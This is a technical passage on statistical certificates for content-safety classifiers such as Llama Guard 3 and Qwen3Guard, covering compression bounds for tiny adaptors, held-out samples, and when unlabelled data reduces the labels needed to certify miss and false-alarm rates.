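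Their own method, LoRA-GT, trains one to four numbers per layer. These numbers set how far all the layer's weight matrices move along fixed directions, which a stored random seed can reproduce. After training, the method rounds (quantises) each number to one of a few levels. At 2 bits, the levels are −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale that all layers share. The larger Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, so one number per layer takes 64 bits and the shared scale takes another 16, for a total of 80 bits. With a separate scale for each layer, the total would be 576 bits.

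Suppose an 80-bit adaptor makes no errors on 792 training labels. Recording its length adds 11 bits, so the penalty is 91 × ln 2, or 63.1. The logarithmic term adds 6.7. The certificate is then

1 − exp(−69.8/792) = 8.4%,

before a few more bits for the seed and for the choice among configurations. If the same 792 labels had been held out, a clean result would certify an error of 0.4%.

The next table gives how many labels it takes to certify an error of 1% at 95% confidence when the filter makes no errors on them. The two longer descriptions are sizes that Lamb and colleagues report for the smaller Llama Guard 3 at 2 bits. LoRA-XS is an intermediate method that trains one tiny matrix for each weight matrix.

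| What training chose using these labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (held-out sample) | 299 |
| LoRA-GT adaptor, 80 bits | 7,050 |
| LoRA-XS adaptor, 2,588 bits | 179,000 |
| Weights for 999 features and a cut-off (VC bound) | 4.1 million |
| Standard LoRA adaptor, 1,974,975 bits | 136 million |

### The certificates of Lamb, Torr and Rudner

Lamb and colleagues adapted five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They used four public benchmarks and two measures of error. The first was 0–1 loss, the share of examples the model misclassified. The second was the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's predicted probability of harm and the true label of 0 or 1, which also penalises badly calibrated probabilities.

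Standard LoRA's certificate was vacuous in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and error measure, even with 300,567 labels. LoRA-GT's certificate was the tightest in every combination. The ranges below are for the share of wrong marks across the five models. The test errors were measured on separate data, using the quantised adaptors.

| Benchmark | Training labels | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certificate |
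|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within two percentage points of the test error, so a better bound could improve them only slightly. On Egida, the gap is 19 to 24 points, and nearly all of it comes from the bound's penalty for a small sample.

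The size of the underlying model affects the certificate much less than the length of the adaptor's description does. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard's certificate is 16.9% with 8 billion weights and 17.4% with 0.6 billion. Lamb and colleagues found the same advantage for very small adaptors in a model from a third family, Nemotron 4B.

The tighter certificates come with lower accuracy. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. The loss of accuracy is considerable on the small benchmarks, although Lamb and colleagues describe it as generally slight. The smallest Qwen3Guard misclassifies 8.7% of Egida's test examples with LoRA and 16.8% with LoRA-GT. The worst case is the smaller Llama Guard 3 on Aegis, where the error rises from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the loss on BeaverTails comes from having so few trainable parameters, rather than from rounding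 them.

The best rounding precision depends on the sample size. On the two small benchmarks, 2 bits per number gave the tightest certificates on average. On the two large ones, where each extra bit loosens the certificate very little, 4 bits did better because rounding changed the filter less.

A certificate below 100% can still be uninformative. The Brier certificates for LoRA-GT on Egida range from 0.307 to 0.337, which is worse than the 0.25 a filter would score by always giving a 50% probability of harm. On BeaverTails they range from 0.129 to 0.160, which rules out such a filter.

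The certificates also require that nobody used the certification labels to build the underlying model. Its developers may have trained on similar data, but not on the same examples. Lamb and colleagues know of no benchmark that was in the models' training data, though it is hard to confirm that a public dataset was left out. A company can be sure its labels weren't used if it downloads the model first and then labels new outputs.

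### When to hold labels out

Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computing a Chernoff certificate from the held-out part. With very small held-out samples, the compression certificate was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out certificate became tighter than the compression certificate at around 10% of the data on these two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two certificates stayed within 3 points of each other.

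These fractions amount to only about 80 labels on Egida, 130 on OpenAI Moderation and 290 on Aegis. A filter that makes 13 errors on 79 held-out labels gets a Chernoff certificate of 28%, whereas the LoRA-GT certificates computed from all 792 labels are 36% or higher. The held-out approach also works with standard LoRA, which makes fewer errors. If a standard LoRA filter trained on the other 713 labels had an error rate of about 10%, it would make about 8 errors on the 79 held-out labels and get a certificate of 20%.

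Holding out a hundred or more labels is the better choice for most developers. Compression is useful when losing even a hundred labels would seriously hurt training. It also helps developers who repeatedly use the same labels, because the bound covers every adaptor that the code can describe. They can retrain after each look at the errors and still certify the final version. Doing this with a held-out sample requires a correction or a procedure such as CRISP.

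However, choosing the filter with the tightest certificate can mean choosing a worse one. For the smaller Llama Guard 3 on Egida, this rule gave an adaptor with a certificate of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. Choosing by the error on a 10% validation split gave a longer adaptor with a looser certificate, 56.8%, but a lower test error, 16.8%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the two rules gave similar test errors, 21.7% and 20.9%.

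### Certifying the miss rate

All these certificates limit overall error. In the company's log, even a filter that passes everything has an overall error of 0.1%, far below any limit certified in the study.

The company can bound the miss rate by applying the same formula to the harmful training examples alone. R̂ is then the share of these examples that the filter passes, and n is their number. The theorem still applies because the harmful outputs in a random sample are independent draws from all harmful outputs, and because the bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The company still has to fix the code in advance.

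Certifying a miss rate of 10% takes 662 harmful examples if an 80-bit adaptor misses none of the harmful examples it was trained on, compared with 29 in a held-out sample. If the adaptor misses 5% of its harmful training examples, as the company's filter does, certification takes about 4,230. If one output in a thousand is harmful, the company would have to label about 4.2 million random outputs to find that many, rather than 180,000 for a held-out sample.

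The log contains only 1,000 harmful outputs. Even if people labelled the whole log, an 80-bit adaptor trained on those labels could miss at most 10 of the 1,000 and still be certified to a miss rate of 10% or less. With 50 misses, its certified limit would be 17.3%. A filter that had not been trained on these outputs would have an exact limit of 6.3% with the same 50 misses.

A public dataset such as BeaverTails could supply many more harmful examples, but its responses come from Alpaca-7B, an older open model. The certificate would then cover the classifier's performance on Alpaca-7B's responses, and the company's own model may produce different kinds of harm.

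The company also needs a limit on false alarms, which is easy to certify because harmless examples are plentiful. If an 80-bit adaptor flagged 4,050 of the log's 999,000 harmless outputs, its certified false-alarm rate would be 0.49%, close to the observed 0.41%.

The company needs the fewest labels if training changes even less. For example, it can keep its existing filter and use the labels only to choose among 1,000 thresholds. Recording that choice takes 10 bits, and 94 harmful examples are enough if the filter catches them all at the chosen threshold, the same number as for any 1,000 candidates fixed in advance.

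## What unlabelled data saves when the distribution is known

A VC bound allows for every labelling that a class of classifiers can produce on any inputs, including inputs that the deployed system never generates. A company with an unlimited log knows the distribution of its inputs exactly, so it can work out which classifiers behave differently on its own traffic and ignore all other differences. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for training. It does little to reduce the number needed to check a finished filter, because that number never depended on the class.

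### Counting only the differences that matter

Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai showed in 1991 how to use a known marginal. They measured the distance between two classifiers by how often they disagree on deployment data:

d(f, g) = P( f(x) ≠ g(x) ).

Measuring this takes no labels. The learner then picks K representatives, such that every classifier in the class is within ε/2 of at least one of them. Such a set is an ε/2-cover. Finally, the learner collects labels and returns the representative that makes the fewest errors on them. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, prove that in the realizable setting this gives an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

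n ≥ (48/ε) · ( ln K + ln(1/δ) ).

The proof compares two kinds of representative. At least one is good, meaning it is close to the perfect classifier and has a true error of at most ε/2. The bad ones have a true error above ε. The proof sets a threshold between them, at 2ε/3. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that a given bad representative's error on n labelled examples falls below the threshold is at most exp(−nε/18), and the chance that the good one's error rises above it is at most exp(−nε/48). Adding these chances over all K representatives gives at most K · exp(−nε/48), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula, which does not include the VC dimension.

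The earlier filter, which compares a weighted sum of 999 features with a cut-off, belongs to a class with VC dimension 1,000. Suppose that on the deployed traffic all 999 features change linearly with one underlying quantity, such as the amount of technical detail in a response. Every weighted sum then also changes linearly with that quantity, so each filter flags either everything above some level or everything below it. With 500 evenly spaced levels in each direction, 1,000 representatives are enough to come within 0.1% of any filter in the class. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so at a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence the formula requires about 47,500 labels, compared with 4.1 million for the VC bound. Because the representatives are so close together, applying the Chernoff bound directly reduces this to about 3,100.

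An ordinary learner that had no information about the marginal might do just as well on this traffic, since its labelled examples would lie on the same line, but its developer couldn't guarantee this in advance.

A distance of 0.1% is too coarse for a safety filter. Only 0.1% of the company's outputs are harmful, so two filters that disagree on 0.1% of outputs may disagree on every harmful one. To keep the miss frequency within 0.01%, the company would need 10,000 levels in each direction. The logarithm of K rises only from 6.9 to 9.9, but ε is a hundred times smaller, so the formula requires about 6.2 million labels. Knowing the marginal reduces the term for the class's complexity, but the formula still divides by ε.

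The company can do better by treating the 20,000 representatives as candidate filters and testing them on harmful examples alone. With the correction for K candidates, certifying the chosen filter then takes 123 harmful examples, provided it misses none of them. This also works in the agnostic setting, although every candidate may fail the test.

Unlabelled outputs can also supply the certificate when a perfect classifier exists. Suppose a single threshold separates harmful from harmless outputs, and the labels so far place it between scores of 0.60 and 0.70. If 300 of the million outputs in the log have scores in that range, any threshold within it misclassifies at most 300 outputs. The threshold that divides the 300 in half misclassifies at most 150. Matti Kääriäinen proposed choosing this central classifier in 2005. Mey and Loog (2020) report in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*,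 a survey of learning from both labelled and unlabelled data, that choosing the centre can improve the error bound by a factor of at most two. No single threshold is perfect on the company's log, so this certificate would be false there.

### Marginals that are as hard as any

None of this contradicts the worst-case lower limits, because some marginals are as hard as the worst case even when the learner knows them. The lower limit for VC classes comes from one fixed marginal, which has 1,000 rare outputs whose labels a learner can only guess until it sees them. A learner that knows this marginal knows which rare outputs exist but not their labels, so it still needs about 17,000 labelled examples at a tolerance of 1%.

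The size of the cover reflects this difficulty. The next table applies the formula to three cases for a class of VC dimension 1,000, again at a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence. The last row uses Golovnev and colleagues' limit on the size of a cover, which they prove for every marginal.

| Marginal | ln K | Labels from the cover formula |
|---|---|---|
| All features move together | 6.9 | 47,500 |
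| 1,000 rare outputs with unrelated labels | at least 316 | at least 1.5 million |
| Any marginal | at most about 12,200 | at most about 58 million |

The cover formula requires fewer labels than the VC bound's 4.1 million only when ln K is below about 860. The cover saves no labels if the guarantee must hold for every marginal distribution, because the guarantee must then allow for the hardest one. Whether the company saves any labels depends on its own traffic.

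### The dispute over a constant factor

It is fairer to compare, for each marginal separately, the number of labels an ordinary learner needs with the number needed by a learner who knows that marginal. Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and Dávid Pál conjectured in 2008 that the ratio is never more than a constant. In Mey and Loog's statement of the conjecture, the constant may depend on the hypothesis class but not on the marginal, and each learner faces the labelling that is hardest for it. The conjecture has a realizable version and an agnostic version. Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved the realizable version for thresholds under smooth distributions on a line, and the agnostic version for thresholds and for unions of intervals.

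A constant that depends on the class can still be large. In 2013, Malte Darnstädt, Hans Ulrich Simon and Balázs Szörényi proved that, in the realizable setting, the ratio is at most of order

d · log(1/ε)

for a class of finite VC dimension d that includes the two classifiers that flag everything and nothing. Their result lets the ordinary learner make twice as many errors. It comes close to confirming the conjecture, but for a dimension of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1% it still permits a saving by a factor in the thousands.

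They also showed that the conjecture fails when the VC dimension is infinite. In their example, each input is a string of zeros and ones of any length, and each classifier copies the digit in one position. They allow only marginals under which nearly all positions almost always contain a zero. A learner who knows the marginal can replace the classifiers for those positions with one that always answers zero, and then learn from finitely many labels. For a learner who doesn't know the marginal, no finite number of labels is enough for all these marginals.

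Golovnev and colleagues measured the gap for a finite version of this class. Each input has n yes-or-no features, and classifier i flags an input exactly when feature i is present. The class's VC dimension is log₂ n, rounded down. In their hard input distributions, one feature is present half the time and each of the others is present rarely, say 1% of the time.

A learner that knows which feature is the common one needs five labels. If that feature matches all five, the learner uses it. If it doesn't, the learner passes everything, which is wrong on 1% of inputs. When a rare feature is the true one, the common feature matches all five labels by chance 3% of the time. A learner that doesn't know the input distribution must rule out n features, which takes a number of labels that grows with log n. The gap between the two learners therefore grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so the limit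 of Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi is nearly tight.

However, the gap is tiny in practice. When rare features are present 1% of the time, the proof shows that an ordinary learner can fail with up to ln(n)/13.8 labels, where n is the number of features. That limit reaches five labels only with about 10³⁰ features.

For the class of all possible classifiers on a finite set of inputs, Golovnev and colleagues prove that knowing the marginal barely reduces the number of labels needed. Any learner that fits its labels perfectly needs no more labels than the best learner that knows the marginal, if the first is allowed twice the error and twice the failure probability. This is because the labels of unseen inputs could all be reversed without changing the sample. Whatever a learner predicts for those inputs, it is wrong on at least half of their probability under one of the two labellings. The same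 applies to the company's tail if the company assumes nothing about where harm can be.

Most practical classes lie between these extremes, including filters that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. For these filters, Golovnev and colleagues knew only that the gap is at least a constant and at most proportional to the number of features.

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) use a stricter test in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* Unlabelled data counts as helping only if it makes the worst-case error fall at a faster rate as labels accumulate. A constant-factor improvement doesn't count, even if the factor is as large as the VC dimension. The number of unlabelled outputs must also be a fixed function of the number of labelled ones.

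Under this test, if no ordinary learner can solve a problem, adding a fixed amount of unlabelled data doesn't make it solvable. If ℓ labelled and u unlabelled outputs were enough, an ordinary learner could collect ℓ + u labelled outputs and ignore the labels on u of them. This argument doesn't apply to the infinite class above, but only because no fixed amount of unlabelled data is enough for every marginal.

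Göpfert and colleagues also prove a negative result for the agnostic setting. Suppose two classifiers disagree on some region, and the chance that an output there is harmful may be slightly above or below one half. Both cases can have the same marginal, so only labels can distinguish them. Under a mild condition on the region, the excess error of any learner shrinks no faster than 1/√ℓ, even if the learner knows the marginal. This supports the agnostic conjecture when the labels may vary this freely. In 2020, Mey and Loog still listed an agnostic counterpart to the theorem of Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi as an open problem.

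### Assuming that the marginal is informative about labels

Unlabelled data can save more if the distribution of inputs contains clues about the labels. Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme example with two types of input, in which the more common type is also more likely to have label 1. A learner can solve it by counting inputs and ignoring the labels. They combine this example with an ordinary learning problem to get one where unlabelled data reduces the excess error with ℓ labels from order 1/√ℓ to order 1/ℓ. With 1,000 labels, that is a reduction from order 3% to order 0.1%. Their construction uses about ℓ² unlabelled inputs, which here is a million.

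Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum proposed a general way to express such assumptions in 2010. A compatibility function χ(h, x) gives a value between 0 and 1 for how well classifier h suits input x. It might be low, for example, if x lies close to the boundary between what h flags and what it passes, which favours boundaries that run through sparse regions. The average of 1 − χ is an error that the company can estimate without labels. The learner keeps only the classifiers for which this error is at most t, and chooses among them with labels. In the form that Mey and Loog give, the number of labels needed is at most

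(32/ε²) · ( VC(H_t) + ln(2/δ) ),

where H_t is the set of classifiers that remain, with a small allowance for estimating compatibility from a finite log. At a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, reducing the VC dimension from 1,000 to 10 lowers this number from 321 million to 4.4 million.

The guarantee compares the learned classifier with the best compatible one. If the best filter's boundary passes through a dense region of the traffic, the learner discards that filter before using any labels. More labels can't reverse this mistake, and more unlabelled data only makes it more certain that the filter will be excluded.

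A stronger assumption is that every cluster of similar outputs has a single correct label. The company would then need only enough labels to identify the correct one for each cluster. Philippe Rigollet showed in 2007 that with known clusters and a majority vote in each, the expected excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels, as long as each cluster has a clear majority. Rare clusters delay this improvement. The company would need about 3,000 random labels to have a 95% chance of finding a purely harmful cluster that makes up 0.1% of the traffic. If the clusters have to be estimated, the unlabelled sample must grow exponentially with the labelled one to keep the same rate.

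Labelling a cluster by majority vote can miss harmful outputs even when the majority is clear. Suppose a cluster of 20,000 chemistry answers includes 60 recipes for poisons. The majority vote passes the whole cluster, which adds only 0.006% to the overall error but misses 6% of the company's harmful outputs.

Unlabelled data may not reduce the number of labels needed, even when the data really does form clusters. Aarti Singh, Robert Nowak and Xiaojin Zhu found that clusters help when the gaps between them are wide enough for the unlabelled sample to reveal but too narrow for the labelled sample to reveal. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, ignoring constants, a million unlabelled outputs can reveal gaps of about 0.25 and 1,000 labelled ones can reveal gaps of about 0.5, so unlabelled data has a clear advantage only for gaps between these widths.

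Co-training makes another assumption, that either of two parts of each input is enough to determine the label. Blum and Tom Mitchell applied it to web pages in 1998, using the text of a page and the text of links to it as the two parts. For a safety filter, the parts could be the prompt and the response. The learner discards pairs of classifiers that disagree too often on unlabelled data.

A harmful answer to an innocent-looking question breaks this assumption entirely. Karthik Sridharan and Sham Kakade calculated what happens when the assumption is only roughly true. If either part contains up to ε_info of information about the label that the other lacks, their error bound rises by √ε_info. To keep that increase within the company's 0.01% limit on the miss frequency, ε_info can be at most one hundred-millionth.

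Mey and Loog warn that developers usually can't verify these assumptions, and that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when they are wrong. A validation sample offers some protection. Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman use labelled data to choose how strongly their regression method relies on the marginal, including not at all. This adds an error of order ln(n)/n. For certification, it is safest to use the assumption in training and then test the finished filter on a held-out sample. If the assumption is false, the filter may fail the test, but the certificate remains valid.

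### Confirmed harmful examples and an unlabelled log

A company often has a collection of confirmed harmful outputs, from user reports or its own testers, as well as an unlabelled log. Learning from these two sources is positive-and-unlabelled learning. In the realizable setting, the basic method considers only classifiers that flag every confirmed example, and picks the one that flags the fewest outputs in the log. If the confirmed examples are a random sample of all harmful outputs, this takes at most on the order of

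( d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

examples of each kind. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove that the number of positive examples is close to the minimum. Their lower limit for unlabelled examples depends on a different measure of the class, the claw number, which is never larger than the VC dimension.

For a finished filter, the same two sources can replace almost all the random labels. A random sample of 179 harmful outputs is enough to certify the miss rate with an 81% chance of passing, and the company no longer has to search 180,000 outputs to find them. The log puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because the filter flags only 5,000 of the million logged outputs. Even if every flagged output were harmless, the false-alarm rate in the log would be only about 0.5%.

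A random sample of harmful outputs is hard to get, because people report what they notice. Mansouri and Ben-David describe this bias with a ratio r. They require every set of harmful outputs to have a share of the collected examples that is at least r times its share of all harmful outputs. Training then takes about 1/r times as many harmful examples as it would with a random sample.

The company can also use r to adjust a certificate, but it cannot learn r from the reports or the log. If r is 0.5, misses that make up 10% of all harmful outputs make up at least 5% of the collected ones, so the company must certify a limit of 5% on its collection. That takes 59 examples without a miss instead of 29. If r is 0.1, the limit is 1% and it takes 299 examples. If users never report harmful answers that they deliberately asked for, r is zero and no number of reports is enough.

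In the agnostic setting, the learner also needs to know the prevalence. If it does, learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples of each kind, up to a logarithmic factor. If it doesn't, Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the error can be as high as

max(α, 1 − α) / min(α, 1 − α)

times that of the best classifier in the class, where α is the prevalence. At the company's prevalence of 0.1%, this factor is 999.

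The proof uses a single output that is sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless, perhaps because its effect depends on who receives it. The confirmed examples and the log contain only copies of this output, whether it is harmful 0.1% or 99.9% of the time, so a learner cannot tell from them which rate is true. If it guesses wrong, it makes 999 times as many errors as necessary.

A rough estimate of the prevalence removes most of this penalty. Mansouri and Ben-David give a method that weights errors on confirmed examples by twice the estimated prevalence. If the estimate is between 25% too low and 50% too high, the factor is at most two, apart from sampling error. The company would need to label roughly 45,000 randomly chosen examples to get an estimate that good.

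### Testing how well a class could do

Before paying for training labels, the company may want to know whether any filter of a given kind could be accurate enough. Blum and Hu (2017), in *Active Tolerant Testing*, estimate the error of the best classifier in a class to within ±ε, without finding that classifier. Their main result concerns classifiers that flag up to d separate intervals on a line, a class with VC dimension 2d. The method draws on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/ε) unlabelled examples and requests labels for on the order of

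(1/ε⁶) · log(1/ε)

of them. The number of labels doesn't depend on d.

The method divides the line into segments that contain equal shares of the data. It selects some of these segments at random and estimates how far the error in them falls as the classifier uses more intervals. This is enough to estimate the lowest error that d intervals could achieve on the whole line. The estimate is within the margin with probability at least two thirds, and taking the median of repeated runs raises that probability.

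A label requirement on the order of 1/ε⁶ is too high for most purposes. With a margin of five percentage points, and ignoring constants, the method needs about 190 million labels. Training the classifier takes on the order of d/ε² labels, or 400 per interval, so the test needs fewer labels than training only when d, the number of intervals, exceeds about 480,000.

Blum and Hu's simplest example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, is far more practical. It gives each new output the label of the most similar output in its training pool. To predict the classifier's error, the company draws a random output, finds its nearest neighbour in the still unlabelled pool, and has people label both. The share of pairs with different labels estimates the error the classifier would have if people labelled the whole pool. With 600 pairs, which need at most 1,200 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper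 limit on that error five percentage points above the observed rate at 95% confidence, whether the pool contains 10,000 outputs or 10 million.

The company must be able to choose which outputs to label. If the outputs were chosen at random, it would need enough labels for two to fall on similar outputs, and that number can grow roughly with the square root of the pool's size. The test also measures overall error rather than the miss rate. Among 600 random outputs from the company's system, fewer than one would be harmful on average, so the company would learn almost nothing about the miss rate from the pairs.

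## The extra cost when the distribution is unknown

A learner that knows the marginal exactly can use a cover to reduce the number of examples it needs, but the company has only its log, which is a finite sample from that marginal. In two 2026 papers, Dughmi and Pour show that a learner without this knowledge needs roughly the square of the number of examples needed when the marginal is known. The additional examples can all be unlabelled, but the only known method for this takes far too much computation to run.

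### Smart learning and why it fails

In *Smart PAC-Learners*, Darnstädt and Simon (2011) started with a more ambitious goal, a "smart" learner that, without knowing the marginal, needs about as few labels as the best learner designed for it. Standard PAC bounds describe the hardest marginal, so they don't settle whether one learner could also match the best learner for each easier marginal.

For a finite class on a finite set of inputs, Darnstädt and Simon prove that one learner can do this for most marginals. Let δ*(ε, m) be the lowest failure probability that a specialist can reach on a given marginal with m labels and a tolerance of ε. On all but a share of about 2/c of the marginals, their learner has a failure probability of at most

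c · δ*(ε, m)

at a tolerance of 2ε. With c = 20, the result covers about 90% of marginals, but the learner may make twice as many errors as the specialist and fail 20 times as often.

In the proof, the learner knows how likely each classifier is to be the correct one. It discards those that contradict the labels and picks one of the rest at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A specialist would instead choose the best classifier, h*, which is more than ε away from the correct one with some probability p. Given the labels, the learner's pick has the same distribution as the correct classifier, so it is also more than ε away from h* with probability p. If both are within ε of h*, they are within 2ε of each other. The learner's pick is therefore more than 2ε away from the correct classifier with probability at most 2p, and the learner doesn't need the marginal to make it.

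The result covers only most marginals because an opponent who chooses the marginal as well as the correct classifier is much stronger. What counts as "most" depends on weights that someone must assign to the marginals before designing the learner. The company cannot tell whether its own traffic is one of the exceptions.

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) prove in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* that the exceptions are unavoidable. They use the earlier example of classifiers that each copy one of infinitely many features, nearly all of them rare. A learner that knows the marginal needs on the order of 1/ε² + ln(1/δ)/ε labels. Without knowing it, no finite number of labels is enough for all these marginals, even if the learner only has to reach an error of 49% with probability 1%. These classifiers are not unusual, since filters based on a weighted sum of features include all of them.

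### Competing only with what unlabelled data can confirm

Dughmi and Pour trace the failure to marginals that look alike. Suppose a specialist assumes that only feature 7 is common, so it treats a match with any other feature as a coincidence. If feature 12 is also common and determines harm, the specialist may be wrong on half of all outputs. A sample of outputs might not reveal the mistake, because when there are enough rare features, some appear in half the sample by chance. Nobody can then tell from the sample whether feature 12 is common.

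In such a case the specialist is accurate on its own marginal, but nobody could know this before seeing labels. Dughmi and Pour therefore ask a learner to match only the error rates that unlabelled data can confirm. They define this requirement in three steps, all for the realizable setting.

Let ε_A(D, m) be the expected error of learner A on marginal D after m labelled examples, for whichever labelling in the class is hardest for A. A sound certifier for A is a function C that takes m unlabelled examples, returns a number between 0 and 1, and satisfies

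E[C(S)] ≥ ε_A(D′, m) for every marginal D′ and every m,

where S is a sample of m draws from D′.

An error rate ε(D, m) is certifiable if, for every marginal D, there is a learner designed for D and a sound certifier for that learner such that

E[C(S)] ≤ ε(D, m) for every m,

where S now comes from D itself. The certifier may be designed for D too, but it has to remain sound on every other marginal. If D looks like a marginal on which the learner does badly, the certifier must return high values on both.

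Finally, a learner A is relatively (α, σ)-smart if

ε_A(D, σ(m, η)) ≤ α · ε(D, m) + η

for every certifiable error rate, every marginal D, every m and every η between 0 and 1. Here σ(m, η) is the number of labelled examples that A needs to compete with a specialist that has m. Its error may be α times as large, plus a small amount η.

A sound certifier gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate, because it only has to be right on average. If a learner has an error of 10%, a certifier that returns either 0% or 20%, with equal probability, is sound even though it understates the error half the time. Dughmi and Pour use certifiers only as a standard of comparison, and their learners don't produce one.

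### When the majority label is enough

In the earlier example of a million equally likely outputs, all but at most 1,000 share a label. The majority learner, which gives every output the most common label in its sample, therefore has an expected error of at most about 0.2% after one labelled example.

The same learner does badly if the system produces only 2,000 different outputs, because half of them could then be exceptions. A certifier can recognise this distribution by counting repeated outputs. Among m draws from N equally likely outputs, the expected number of matching pairs is m(m − 1)/(2N). With 100 draws, that is about 2.5 pairs for 2,000 outputs and 0.005 for a million.

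Other marginals are harder to recognise. Suppose 90% of draws come evenly from the whole million and the other 10% come from a group of 1,000 outputs that the certifier cannot identify. If these 1,000 are the exceptions, the majority learner's error is about 10%, so a sound certifier must return at least 10% on average. But 100 draws have only about a 5% chance of containing a repeat from the group, and draws without such a repeat look like draws from the even distribution. The certifier must therefore return at least about 5% on average when the distribution is even, although the learner's true error is then only 0.1%.

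Dughmi and Pour certify the low error with on the order of √n draws by using a uniformity test, which checks whether n outcomes are equally likely. If they are, two draws match with probability 1/n. If the distribution differs from the uniform one by ξ in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event), two draws match with probability at least (1 + 4ξ²)/n. The test splits the sample into groups, calculates the share of matching pairs in each, and accepts the distribution as uniform if that share is below (1 + 2ξ²)/n in at least half the groups. The certifier returns a small multiple of the permitted share of exceptions if the test accepts, and 1 otherwise.

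The number of draws for this test, with failure probability δ, is

1,152 · √n · ln(2/δ) / ξ².

√n is therefore correct only as a growth rate for a fixed difference ξ. With a million outputs and both ξ and δ at 10%, the formula gives about 345 million draws, hundreds of times the number of outputs. If ξ were as small as 1/√n, the number of draws required would rise to the order of n^1.5. In their formal proof, Dughmi and Pour allow many more exceptions, nearly n, and use slightly more than √n draws. The certifiable error then falls towards zero as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.

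### The birthday argument

The same reasoning about repeats shows a limit on every certifier, whatever the class. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. If a pool is much larger than m², m draws from it will probably all be different.

Suppose someone draws M outputs from the true marginal D and calls this pool S. Picking m of them at random without repetition gives exactly the same kind of sample as m fresh draws from D. Now let D_S be the marginal under which only the outputs in S occur, all equally often. Draws from D_S can repeat, but the probability that m draws are all different is

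Γ = M(M − 1) ⋯ (M − m + 1) / M^m,

which is at least 1 − m(m − 1)/(2M). Unless there is a repeat, the certifier sees the same kind of sample from D_S as from D.

The average value that the certifier returns on D_S is therefore at most Γ times its average on D, plus 1 − Γ for samples with repeats. Because it is sound, that value is never below the learner's error on D_S. Averaged over all pools S, this gives

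E[ ε_A(D_S, m) ] ≤ Γ · ε(D, m) + (1 − Γ).

For example, suppose a certifier confirms an error of 2% from 100 unlabelled outputs. If those outputs are drawn from a pool of 100,000, the chance of a repeat is 4.8%, and the specialist's expected error on a random pool of this size is at most 6.7%. The certifier therefore cannot confirm a low error for D unless the specialist also has a low expected error on these much smaller pools of about m² outputs each.

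A learner that doesn't know D can work with such a pool directly. The one-inclusion graph learner, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1994, lists every labelling that the class allows for the labelled outputs and the new one together. When two labellings differ on only one output, the learner decides in advance which to use if that output's label is hidden. It chooses so that, whichever labelling is correct, it gets as few outputs wrong as possible when each label is hidden in turn.

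With M − 1 labels, this learner's expected error on D is at most e times the best achievable error on a random pool of M outputs, where e is about 2.718. The factor arises because M − 1 draws from the pool miss any given output with a probability of at least 1/e. Combined with the birthday bound, this gives an expected error of at most

e · ε(D, m) + η with (e/η) · m² labels.

For m = 100 and η = 0.1, this comes to about 272,000 labels. The formula does not include the VC dimension, so the guarantee holds even for classes whose VC dimension is infinite.

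### Why the square is nearly necessary

Dughmi and Pour also prove that no learner can do much better if all its examples have labels. For any β above zero, a number of labels that grows as m^(2−β) is not enough, even if the learner's error is allowed to be larger by any constant factor.

The proof uses a very large collection of sets, each containing n outputs. Any two sets share only a vanishing fraction of their outputs. Each set has its own classifier, which assigns random labels inside the set and the label 1 everywhere else. The system produces the outputs of one set, each equally often.

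A specialist that knows the set needs only a few labels to decide between that set's classifier and a constant answer, and slightly more than √n unlabelled draws to confirm that the outputs come evenly from the set. A learner that doesn't know the set is wrong nearly half the time until it has close to n labels, which is almost the square of the number of draws the specialist needs. This is because almost any sample of fewer than about n outputs fits a huge number of sets, and about half of their classifiers give the next output one label while the rest give it the other.

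### Learners that simply fit their labels

The one-inclusion graph is rarely practical because the number of labellings to consider can grow very quickly. In the realizable setting, empirical risk minimisation returns a classifier that fits all the training labels. In March 2026 it was still an open question whether such consistent learners could also be relatively smart, and there was good reason to doubt it.

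Suppose up to 50,000 of a million equally likely outputs are exceptions to the majority label. The correct classifier labels 950,000 outputs 0 and 50,000 outputs 1, and the learner has labels for 10,000 different outputs, of which 9,500 are 0. Another classifier in the class matches all these labels and labels every other output 1. Its only exceptions are the 9,500 zeros, well under the limit of 50,000. A learner that chooses this classifier is wrong on 94% of all outputs, while the majority learner would be wrong on only 5%.

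With enough labels, the problem disappears. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, published in September, prove that every learner that returns a consistent classifier from the class has an expected error of at most

128 · ε(D, m) + η with 256(m + 1)²/η labels.

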